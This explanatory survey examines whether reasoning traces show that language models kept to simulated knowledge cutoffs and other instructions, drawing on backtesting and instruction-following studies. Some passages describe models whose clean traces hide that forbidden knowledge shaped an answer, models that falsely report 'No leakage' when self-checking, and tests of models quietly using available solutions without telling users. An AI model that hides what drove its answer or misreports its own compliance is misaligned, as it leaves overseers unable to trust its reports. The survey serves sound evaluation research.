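# Can reasoning traces show whether a language model kept to a knowledge cutoff or another constraint?

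## What does it mean to check a constraint by reading a model's reasoning?

Large language models often write out a line of reasoning before they answer. People who give a model a rule often read this text, called the reasoning trace, to check whether the model followed the rule. One such rule is the simulated cutoff, an instruction to answer as though the model knew nothing after a given date.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2024 US presidential election as its example. Suppose a researcher wants to test how well a model forecasts. She asks it for the probability that a certain candidate will win, and tells it to "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". The model's training text runs into 2025, so it includes the result many times. The model writes a few paragraphs on incumbency, polling and how often parties hold on to the White House,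 mentions no event later than 2022, and gives a number. The researcher reads the paragraphs, finds nothing that breaks her instruction, and records the number as a forecast. It is unclear whether the paragraphs justify treating it as one.

### Why researchers want a simulated cutoff

Backtesting, which is routine in finance, means scoring a forecaster on past events as if they had not yet happened. *Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems on language models, gives the example of a rule that a company is undervalued if its market value is less than ten times last year's earnings. The rule can be backtested by running it over historical data and adding up the returns. Unlike the rule, a human trader remembers how things turned out and cannot say what she would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote, so firms judge traders only on their future returns.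 FutureSearch considers language models more like the trader than the rule.

The alternative to backtesting is to ask a model about events whose outcomes aren't yet known, then wait to see what happens. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the wait can last months or years, while a developer comparing one release with the next needs an answer now.

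Backtests can instead use only events that happened after the model's training data ended, so the model doesn't know the outcomes and doesn't have to be told to ignore them. Paleka and colleagues show that the window for such events is shrinking, because training data now runs closer to a model's release date and the next model arrives sooner. Having fewer questions makes scores noisier, and the remaining questions cover only short-range forecasts, which may be a poor guide to forecasts over years. Comparing several models is harder still because, as Li and colleagues note, the events must postdate every model's cutoff, so the newest model limits which events can be used.

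A simulated cutoff would end the shortage of test questions if one sentence in a prompt could make a model ignorant of later events, because every question that resolved in the past decade could then be used to test forecasting. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) also mention historical counterfactuals and tracing how scientific ideas developed, where an answer is useful only if it leaves out what came later.

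### Where a model's knowledge sits and where it ends

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts text well. Anthropic (2026) describes the training material of its Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic text from other models, possibly with some user data. The model first learned from this mix in a long phase called pretraining, then went through substantial further training to make it a useful assistant. The final weights do not store the material as separate, dated items, so a researcher cannot simply remove everything from after December 2022.

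Documents are easier to restrict by date than the knowledge in a model's weights. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each forecasting question while the question is still open, and later lets its system search only those pages. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) write in *FinCutBench* that a finance researcher can restrict news and market data by date, but the model may still draw on later facts in its weights, so restricting the documents isn't enough to prevent leakage in a backtest.

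A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers state it in their documentation, sometimes as more than one date. Anthropic distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from a later "training data cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025. Someone who relied on the first date and backtested the model on events from spring 2025 would be testing it on months that its training data covered.

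Researchers can also estimate a model's cutoff date from its answers. *FinCutBench* sorts 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts by the month each fact became public, then looks for the month by which the model's accuracy has dropped to the lower level it keeps for later months.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff measured by Li and colleagues in *FinCutBench* |
|---|---|---|
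| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

These months are approximate. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions many times, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from March to June 2026, and the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from July 2024 to April 2025. A model may also know individual facts from after its measured month. Still, the two OpenAI models answered questions about months after their stated cutoffs, and a backtest that relied on those cutoffs would have counted that knowledge as foresight.

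A model's measured cutoff can also be earlier than its declared one. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a declared cutoff of July 2024 and a measured one of September 2023. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. *Dated Data* (2024) found similarly large mismatches in older models and traced them in part to web crawls whose contents do not match the crawl date.

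A model's account of what it knows can also change with the prompt. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that answered that it had no knowledge of anything after its stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the same model correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. They acknowledge that the answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. They conclude that the safe upper bound on a model's knowledge is its release date, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its system prompt.

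The simulated cutoff is earlier than the real training cutoff and exists only in the prompt. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls the simulated cutoff *t*₀ and the real one *T*. An honest forecast may use information only up to *t*₀. An outcome can leak if it falls after *t*₀ and no later than *T*. In the election case, *t*₀ is 1 January 2023 and *T* is sometime in 2025, so the November 2024 result can leak. This can happen even if the forecasting question was not in the training data, because ordinary news reports from between the two dates contain the answer.

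Leakage is the use of knowledge from after the simulated cutoff, whether or not the text mentions it. Ding and colleagues distinguish it from memorization, which means only that the model learned the later facts. A model that never learned the result of an election cannot leak it, so a test of obedience is meaningful only if the model did learn the result. They also compare two instructions that set the same cutoff, and found that models leaked less when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009".

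### Prompted reasoning, trained reasoning and summaries

A model may write a reasoning trace because the user asks it to reason step by step before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model writes a long trace without being asked because it has been trained to, usually through reinforcement learning (training by reward). Li, Wang and colleagues tested six ordinary models and three reasoning models, so they could study both kinds of trace.

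That comparison is becoming harder to run on a single model. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, reasoning is on by default in the Claude 5 generation, and users cannot turn it off in several models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers therefore cannot compare how well those models obey a constraint with and without reasoning.

Researchers can also read less of Claude's reasoning than they once could. AWS's *Extended thinking* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning text, while customers who want the same from Claude 4 models have to ask their account team. Anthropic now states that no setting in its API returns the raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on most recent Claude models they have to request it. If a summary doesn't mention the forbidden period, an auditor can't tell whether the reasoning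 never referred to it or the summarizer left the reference out.

Faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what produced the answer, is easily confused with monitorability, the degree to which a reader can use the trace to predict or detect a given behaviour. A trace that omits most of what shaped an answer explains it poorly, but it might still let a reader detect one particular kind of misconduct nearly every time.

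### Two kinds of constraint

Some rules concern only the answer, such as "write at most 200 words", "reply in French" and "return valid JSON". A reader can check these without looking at the model's reasoning, and often a program can too. For example, the prompts of *FinCutBench* require a single JSON object holding one of the letters A to D. A parser rejects any other output, and the system prompts the model again, up to 20 times by default.

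Other rules concern the information behind the answer, such as a simulated cutoff or an instruction to ignore a hint. If an evaluator's prompt says the answer is probably C and tells the model to disregard that remark, and the model answers C, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked the problem out or copied the hint. For cutoffs, Ding and colleagues describe validity as a relation between an answer and a date. In their example, a description of Twitter, a sentence about Elon Musk's purchase of the company is acceptable under a cutoff of 2023, but the same sentence violates a cutoff of May 2015.

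The Twitter case is relatively easy to check because the forbidden fact appears in the text. An auditor can split the answer into separate claims, look up when each became public, and mark the late ones. Leakage that a reader can find this way, in the trace or in the answer, is an explicit violation. A forecast is harder to check, because an answer like "0.9" contains no claim with a date. For questions about a single event, Ding and colleagues count any answer that matches the real outcome as leaked. This catches recall, but it also flags a model that kept to the cutoff and happened to be right. Implicit leakage shifts the answer but appears nowhere in the text, so a reader cannot detect it.

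An auditor can check a rule about the answer without reading the model's reasoning. To check a rule about what information the model may use, the auditor would need to see what the model drew on, and the reasoning trace seems to be the closest thing to a record of that. A trace is clean if the auditor finds no explicit violation in it. A clean trace is still only indirect evidence that the model followed the rule, because the model wrote the trace.

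Evaluators sometimes have better records than the reasoning trace. Anthropic tests its models on programming tasks where the solution is already available on the computer, for instance in a newer version of the software, and measures how often the model uses it without telling the user. In such a test, an evaluator can log which files the model opened, but there is no similar log of when a model uses knowledge stored in its weights.

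### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts do have one advantage for an audit: they can be scored, and scores can give away leakage that no text shows. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*B* = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 0.5 scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.81 and 0.25. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 therefore averages 0.25, which serves as the baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

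Because the score squares the forecast's error, a small leak can improve it disproportionately. Suppose a model would have forecast 0.5 without leaked information, and a vague memory of the result moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.75. Its score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which is three quarters of the improvement that full recall would bring. Zhang and Stadie prove the general form of this relation.

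A single good backtest score doesn't show whether a model kept to a cutoff. Zhang and Stadie explain that the score combines forecasting skill, legitimate knowledge of recent conditions, and leakage, so a forecast of 0.9 for an event that happened could reflect any of them. Averaging over many questions can help separate these sources, though simply comparing scores before and after a model's cutoff can mislead. Li and colleagues used such averages, along with checks on question difficulty, and found that models told to respect a simulated cutoff still did better on events they had seen in training, even when their traces appeared free of leakage.

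The researcher with her election forecast needs to find out whether writing out the reasoning makes the model keep to the cutoff, whether a clean trace certifies that the answer is clean too, and whether the trace will show it if the model broke the rule. The answers to these questions can differ. A trace that cites Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race in July 2024 is reason enough to throw the forecast out, whether or not a clean trace would certify an answer. A trace with no such slip is equally consistent with a model that used only what people knew at the end of 2022 and a model that used the election result but left it out of the text.

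## Does step-by-step reasoning make a model keep to a knowledge cutoff?

Experiments have found that asking a model to reason step by step before it answers can make it better or worse at keeping to a simulated knowledge cutoff, depending mostly on the kind of question. Reasoning might help because a model that writes down when something happened can compare that date with the cutoff. It might hurt if writing about a topic brings up later events that a quick answer would have avoided.

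### Reasoning in place of a ban

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks with a simulated cutoff. The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro released between August and October 2024, so they are now two years old. One task was to predict the share price of a large technology company a year after the cutoff. Another was to give the exact date of an unforeseeable event, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia in January 2012. The other two tasks were open-ended. One asked for five facts about a Wikipedia topic, and the other asked for notable computer science papers from a given year.

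For share prices and events, Liu and colleagues first checked the model's memory by asking the same question with no cutoff. They kept only the questions that the model got right, so that it had something to leak. They then counted a price forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price:

|*P*′ − *P*| / *P* < 0.03

Here *P*′ is the forecast and *P* the actual closing price. A good or lucky forecast can also be that close, but luck can't explain most of the results. When the prompt didn't ban later knowledge, 43% of GPT-4o's forecasts and 54% of Claude's were within 0.1% of the actual price a year ahead. Told that it was 30 December 2021 and asked for Apple's price on 30 December 2022, Claude answered 129.93, the exact closing price.

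An answer to an event question counted as a leak if it gave the correct date, since the only honest reply was "I don't know". For the Wikipedia task, a language model checked each fact against the latest version of the page and a version from around the cutoff, and marked facts that only the latest version supported. An automated search looked up when each paper first became available.

The mildest prompt only set a date, for instance by telling the model to assume it was 28 January 2012. Another added an explicit ban on using later information. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not include the ban. The table gives the percentage of answers that leaked later information.

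| Model | Question | Date only | Date and ban | Date and reasoning, no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Share price | 86.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Event 7 days after cutoff | 67.3 | 38.0 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | Event 30 days after cutoff | 34.0 | 9.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | Event 1 year after cutoff | 12.1 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Share price | 86.6 | 43.9 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Event 7 days after cutoff | 60.3 | 26.7 | 68.7 |
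| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Event 30 days after cutoff | 34.8 | 5.3 | 42.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Event 1 year after cutoff | 27.9 | 1.9 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Share price | 36.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Event 7 days after cutoff | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Event 30 days after cutoff | 96.6 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Event 1 year after cutoff | 86.1 | 71.7 | 89.6 |

On share prices, reasoning worked about as well as a ban for GPT-4o and Gemini, but it barely helped Claude. On event dates, reasoning did clearly worse than a ban for GPT-4o and Claude. Claude even leaked more with reasoning than when the prompt only set a date. All three models leaked more when the event came soon after the cutoff.

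These figures compare reasoning against a ban. They don't show what reasoning adds to a ban, which the researcher would want to know because she can use both.

Liu and colleagues' prompts, which they print in an appendix, make the comparison even harder to interpret. In the chain-of-thought prompt for share prices, they told the model to "always start with the true stock price" on the cutoff date. A forecast that starts from an old price is less likely to match the new one, so the starting point may have reduced leakage more than the reasoning did. For event dates, they asked for an answer "without explanation" and then ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step", so the models may have written little reasoning.

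When GPT-4o leaked less on share prices, its forecasts were also much further from those of human analysts. Liu and colleagues found that the average distance grew from about $72 when the prompt only set a date to $491 with the ban and $471 with reasoning. Forecasts that far off will rarely come within 3% of the real price, however the model produced them. Gemini did better with the ban, leaking 5.9% of the time and staying within about $85 of the analysts' forecasts.

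A smaller problem is that the share price results are inconsistent. For all three prompts in the table above, Claude's leakage rate for every company listed in the appendix is below its overall rate. With reasoning, for example, the companies range from 51% to 73%, while the overall figure is 79.7%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, though these three prompts rank in the same order in both sets of figures.

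In the open-ended tasks, neither reasoning nor a ban helped much. On Wikipedia topics, between 10% and 24% of responses leaked, whichever prompt the model got. On the papers task, Claude leaked in 66% of its lists when the prompt only set a date, 81% with a ban and 86% with reasoning. The design of the papers task may have contributed to these errors. Models had to list papers published in a certain year, but the cutoff fell partway through that year, so a model that listed the year's best-known papers would often leak.

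### Asking the model to check its own answer

A model can also reason about the cutoff after it has answered. Liu and colleagues tested this with a method they call self-verification, in which they asked the model whether its answer had relied on later information and told it to revise if so. On events seven days after the cutoff, this reduced Claude's leakage from 60.3% to 2.7% and Gemini's from 97.4% to 20.0%. Part of the reduction may have come from the wording, because the follow-up question told the model to use only information from before the cutoff and the first prompt did not.

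Self-verification failed in several ways, sometimes because the model missed the leak. Given a cutoff of 1 July 2018, it listed the paper that introduced the language model BERT, which first appeared in October 2018, then checked the list and replied "No leakage." In 294 such checks on its own lists of papers, GPT-4o reported leakage 44 times, although about 80% of the lists contained leakage.

At other times the model flagged a problem but didn't fix it. With a cutoff at the end of 2011, one response mentioned that Facebook had gone public in May 2012, and the revised version mentioned that the 2012 offering had raised $16 billion. In another case, a model predicted a Microsoft share price of 256.06, when the real price was 258.09. Asked to check, it replied that it couldn't make a prediction without using later information, so it would keep its first answer.

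Liu and colleagues also gave the share price forecasts to a copy of the model that had not seen the earlier conversation. Claude's leakage fell from 21.3% to 0.1%, but GPT-4o's rose from 1.5% to 19.7%. Whether a second look reduces leakage seems to depend heavily on the model and on what it is shown.

### Wording, placement and training

Ding and colleagues built on the event and Wikipedia tasks from *ExAnte*. They found that an explicit ban works better than "assume today is" a given date, and that a constraint reduces leakage more when it comes before the question than after it. They had reason to expect the opposite order to work better, since an instruction at the end of the prompt is closer to the answer. They argue that a model with a stable grasp of the cutoff would not be so sensitive to how or where the prompt states it.

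They also tried chain-of-thought prompting on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Some of their prompts contained an explicit ban and others only set a date, so the reasoning was sometimes added to a ban. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered leakage on event dates from 76.8% to 56.0% in the 7B model and from 69.8% to 62.2% in the 14B model. Including a few worked examples lowered it much further, to about 20% in both models, and self-verification lowered it to 29.5% in the 7B model and 15.2% in the 14B model.

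On Wikipedia topics, reasoning changed leakage by less than one percentage point in either model. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a model had to list five facts about the actress Emma Watson as of 1 January 2011. Its first answer included two events from 2014, her appointment as a UN Women Goodwill Ambassador and her graduation from Brown University. The model gave the same five facts when asked to reason step by step.

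Training worked best. Ding and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-5.4, a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, and had it write a short critique of whether the answer was admissible under the cutoff. For event questions, they also gave it the event's true date, so it mainly had to compare two dates. One candidate answer gave the date of the July 2018 rescue of a boys' football team from a Thai cave, but the cutoff was a month earlier. GPT-5.4 wrote that the rescue had not happened yet and that the right response was "I don't know". Ding and colleagues then trained the Qwen models to write such critiques themselves.

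On average, this reduced leakage by 41.9 percentage points in the smaller model and 37.8 in the larger one, compared with a plain prompt. Each figure is the mean of two very different changes:

| Model | Events, before | Events, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 0.8% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 5.8% | 23.3% | 11.8% |

The drop on events is less convincing than the Wikipedia results. Every cutoff in the events test came before the event, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would score perfectly, even though it would also refuse questions about events it was allowed to know. On the Wikipedia test, a model loses accuracy if it refuses or gives vague answers. Accuracy there rose in both models, from 61.7% to 66.2% in the smaller one. When Ding and colleagues trained the smaller model on critiques that checked only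 whether facts were true, its leakage stayed at 22%, so the improvement seems to come from comparing facts with the cutoff. They give no error bars for any of these results.

In these tests, the trained models answered directly without first writing a critique, so their improvement did not depend on visible reasoning. A reader who judged them by whether they wrote out a check against the cutoff would have concluded that they hadn't checked, even though they kept to the cutoff better than the other models in the experiment.

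Ding and colleagues also tested three proprietary models from early 2026, without any special training:

| Model | Event 1 day after cutoff | Event 14 days after cutoff | Event 30 days after cutoff | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 15.8% |

With the cutoff 30 days before the event, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked about as rarely as their 2024 predecessors had with an explicit ban, even though some of the newer models' prompts only set a date. That suggests some progress, although the two test sets differ. With the cutoff one day before the event, all three models gave away the date in nearly half of their answers. Ding and colleagues report only one result per model, not separate results with reasoning on and off, so the table doesn't show whether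 reasoning contributed to the progress.

### When the question doesn't mention the forbidden event

Some questions ask directly for a fact from after the cutoff, such as an election result or the date of a shipwreck. Others don't mention the later event, even though it changes the answer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, use the Tokyo Olympics as an example. Organizers had scheduled the Games for 2020 but held them in 2021 because of COVID-19. A model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Games, because the pandemic came after the cutoff.

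Gao and colleagues wrote 689 questions of this kind, about causally affected events. For comparison, they also wrote 675 questions about plain facts that had changed and 303 about words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock. In their prompts, they firmly banned later knowledge and asked for an answer without explanation. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, the ban worked on about 82.5% of the plain facts and 70% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the causally affected events.

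Reasoning models did much better on those events. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, depending on the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, succeeded on 13% to 15%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48% to 53% and GPT-4o 14% to 20%. The advantage did not extend to word meanings, where o3 scored lower than GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues conclude that questions about affected events require causal reasoning, because the model has to work out what would have happened if the later event had not occurred.

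The scoring allows another explanation. Each of these questions offered two answers, the real outcome and the one expected under the cutoff, and a model succeeded if the ban made it switch to the second. A model that remembers the Games took place in 2021, and is told it must not know anything after 2018, can rule out 2021 and choose the other option. This counts as a success even though the model used the knowledge it was supposed to ignore. Reasoning models may just be better at this kind of elimination.

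A model that knew nothing about the outcome and picked at random would succeed half the time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded only 13% to 15% of the time, so it kept favoring the real outcome despite the ban. The scores for o3 were about 50%, and DeepSeek-R1's were clearly higher. But a score above 50% could come from sound inference about the world as it stood before the cutoff, or from knowing the outcome and avoiding it.

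Some of the expected answers are also open to dispute. One question asks how someone in 2021 would have predicted NVIDIA's share price for 2023, and the expected answer is "gradual growth". A forecaster who kept to the cutoff could well have expected something else. The scoring for word meanings is lenient in another way. It counts a success if the ban moves the model's definition even slightly closer to the older meaning, relative to the newer one.

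### Adding reasoning to a ban

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran these questions with the explicit ban in every prompt and changed only what the model wrote before answering, a comparison that *ExAnte* lacks. They also gave the questions about affected events four options instead of two. Their strict score counts only the expected answer as a success, while their lenient score counts any answer except the real outcome.

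The format appears to matter a great deal. Under the same ban, GPT-4o reached 56.7% on the lenient score, against the 14.4% that Gao and colleagues had reported. Asai and colleagues dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, which may account for some of the difference. The number of options probably matters too, since a random guess avoids the real outcome half the time with two options and three quarters of the time with four. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable with each other, but Asai and colleagues' own prompts can be compared. These are the strict scores for affected events:

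| Model | Ban only | Ban and step-by-step reasoning | Ban and a restated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse at keeping to the cutoff, halving its score. By the lenient measure, the model chose the real outcome 43% of the time with only the ban on later knowledge, and 71% of the time when it also reasoned step by step. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to recall facts related to the question, including later ones, and that these facts lead it to the answer it would have given without a cutoff.

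The last column shows a remedy that takes less compute. Before answering, the model wrote one sentence stating its cutoff, for instance that its knowledge was restricted to events up to 31 December 2020. This improved all three models. Writing before answering is therefore not harmful in itself, and the content seems to matter more than the length.

DeepSeek-R1 succeeded even though Gao and colleagues had forbidden any explanation. The ordinary models therefore had no room to reason, while DeepSeek-R1, as a reasoning model, still wrote a trace before its answer. But GPT-4o did worse when Asai and colleagues gave it room to reason, so the advantage of reasoning models on these questions probably comes from their training, whether that made them better at causal inference or at working out which answer is expected. The third model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, is also a reasoning model, which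 may be why an extra request to think step by step hardly affected it.

Reasoning usually helped on plain facts. It raised GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 71.0% and Llama's from 68.1% to 70.8%, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 80.7% to 77.6%. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 wars, battles and other historical events had ever occurred, under cutoffs up to nine years before the event. Its average score rose from 72.0% with the ban alone to 82.2% with reasoning. The correct answer was always "No", so some of that gain could have come from Llama being more inclined to answer "No" in general. Llama scored highest, at 89.5%, with a prompt that had it restate its cutoff and then mention relevant facts with their years.

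In one of their examples, the model was asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with knowledge ending on 31 December 2020. When it was only told not to use later knowledge, it answered "Yes", although the country had not done so by that date. When it also reasoned step by step, it wrote that the country's legislature had voted for the measure on 9 June 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No". The answer counts as a success, but the trace explicitly violates the constraint, because the model reached the permitted answer by recalling the forbidden fact and comparing its date with the cutoff.

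This suggests that reasoning helps when the question names the forbidden event and the model can recall its date, because the model then only has to compare that date with the cutoff. Reasoning is likely to hurt an ordinary model when the question doesn't mention the event, as with COVID-19 in the question about the Olympics. The model then has to notice that its first answer depends on something it isn't allowed to use, and work out a different one.

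Forecasts are closer to the second case. A model that has to give a probability or an interest rate must produce the number it would have given without knowing the outcome, so it can't just switch to the other option once it recognizes that it knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues found that adding chain-of-thought prompting to a cutoff instruction changed forecast accuracy only slightly.

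Strictly banning later knowledge and asking for an explanation hasn't solved the problem either. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told models to use no knowledge of the world after 15 May 2002, apart from a few statistics in the prompt. They set the current date to 15 May 2005 and asked for an explained forecast of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. They then repeated the prompt with a current date far past the model's release, leaving the cutoff and the statistics unchanged. A model that obeyed the ban would use the same information both times, so its two forecasts should be similar. None of the recent models they tested passed.

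A model that obeyed the cutoff might still have some reason to treat the dates differently, since the economy can change less in three years than in several decades. Still, Eliseev and Seleznev think a failed test should cast serious doubt on a backtest. All of their prompts asked for an explanation, so the test cannot show whether the models would have done better or worse without one.

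## Does reasoning help models follow other instructions?

Reasoning had mixed effects on how well models kept to a simulated cutoff, but it more consistently made them worse at following rules about length, format or wording. In tests from 2025, most models broke such rules more often when they reasoned first, although the strongest models did only slightly worse. When researchers applied rules to the reasoning trace itself, models often broke a rule there while obeying it in the answer.

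### Rules that a program can check

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on two sets of instructions, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. ComplexBench has 1,150 longer instructions whose conditions can depend on each other, so a model that fails one condition automatically fails those that build on it. Both scores are the percentage of rules that the model obeyed in its answer. The reasoning didn't count, so a model couldn't lose points just for writing it out.

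On IFEval, 13 of 14 models scored lower when they reasoned, and on ComplexBench all 14 did. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | IFEval, no reasoning | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, no reasoning | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
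| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

Llama-3-8B lost 16 points on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4, equivalent to about two of the 541 prompts. Li and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the smallest differences may be noise.

Models trained to reason also had only slightly lower scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval and 0.8 lower on ComplexBench with its built-in reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 lower on ComplexBench, though Li and colleagues caution that a reasoning model may have had other extra training.

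The researchers read all 541 IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to find out what went wrong. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and forgot a simple rule like a word limit, or when it added something well-meant that broke a rule, such as English text in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

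These patterns describe the failures but are a poor guide to when reasoning will help, since it can help a model follow a kind of rule in one case and hurt in another. In one example, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet follow an instruction to repeat the user's request before suggesting a name for a fashion company. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues list failing to repeat a prompt exactly among the typical harms of reasoning.

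### Attention to the instruction

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which affects how much that token contributes to the next one. Li and colleagues marked the set *C* of prompt tokens that state the rules, and defined constraint attention as the average weight on those tokens, where *a*ⱼ is the weight on token *j*:

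*α* = (1/|*C*|) Σ *a*ⱼ, summed over every *j* in *C*

They averaged *α* over all the tokens of the answer to get *β*, and compared a run without reasoning to a run with it:

Δ*β* = *β*(without reasoning) − *β*(with reasoning)

In most cases, models attended less to the rules after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the drop was larger on average when reasoning led to a worse answer than when it led to a better one.

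Attention to the instruction would probably drop somewhat even when reasoning does no harm, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1 and a long passage of reasoning adds many tokens that share them. A model may also restate the instruction while it reasons and then attend to its own copy, which the measure doesn't count. The larger drop in cases where reasoning did harm is harder to explain this way, but it is only a correlation, because Li and colleagues did not change the attention directly to test whether that changed how well the models followed instructions.

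Three of the four remedies the researchers tested had drawbacks. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt often lowered scores. On IFEval, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3% with reasoning alone to 44.5% with the examples added. Asking a model to review its reasoning and answer improved 11 of 14 models on IFEval but made 10 of 14 worse on ComplexBench. When models decided for themselves whether an instruction called for reasoning, they often chose to reason when it didn't help.

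The most reliable remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicted whether reasoning would improve the answer. On IFEval, it raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% that the model scored without reasoning. Most of the other models also did slightly better on IFEval without reasoning than with the classifier. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues trained the classifier on half the prompts and tested it on the rest. But for simple rules like these, turning reasoning off may work as well as any other remedy.

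### Longer reasoning

Turning reasoning off is less attractive when the task requires reasoning. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems ranging from primary school exercises to competition questions. Each problem comes with one to three rules, such as replying only in Chinese or using no commas.

None of the 23 models tested followed the rules well. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in 50.7% of its responses, and on average followed 67.1% of the rules in a prompt. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-4B followed every rule in 44.0% of its responses, compared with 41.4% for a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The rules also usually lowered accuracy. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without rules and 64.3% with them.

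Fu and colleagues found that training a model to reason at length often made it worse at following instructions, especially when its traces were long. Limiting the length of the reasoning made models better at following instructions but worse at maths. They suggest that models lose track of an instruction when a long trace separates it from the answer.

By contrast, Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of reasoning and how well models followed instructions. The tasks may explain the difference, since most of IFEval's prompts are simple requests, while competition maths can take thousands of tokens of reasoning. Any correlation in maths may also partly reflect difficulty, because models tend to reason longer on harder problems, and the models in MathIF followed instructions less well on those problems. The experiment that limited the length of reasoning is better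 evidence, because it changed how much a model reasoned about the same problem.

### Rules about the trace itself

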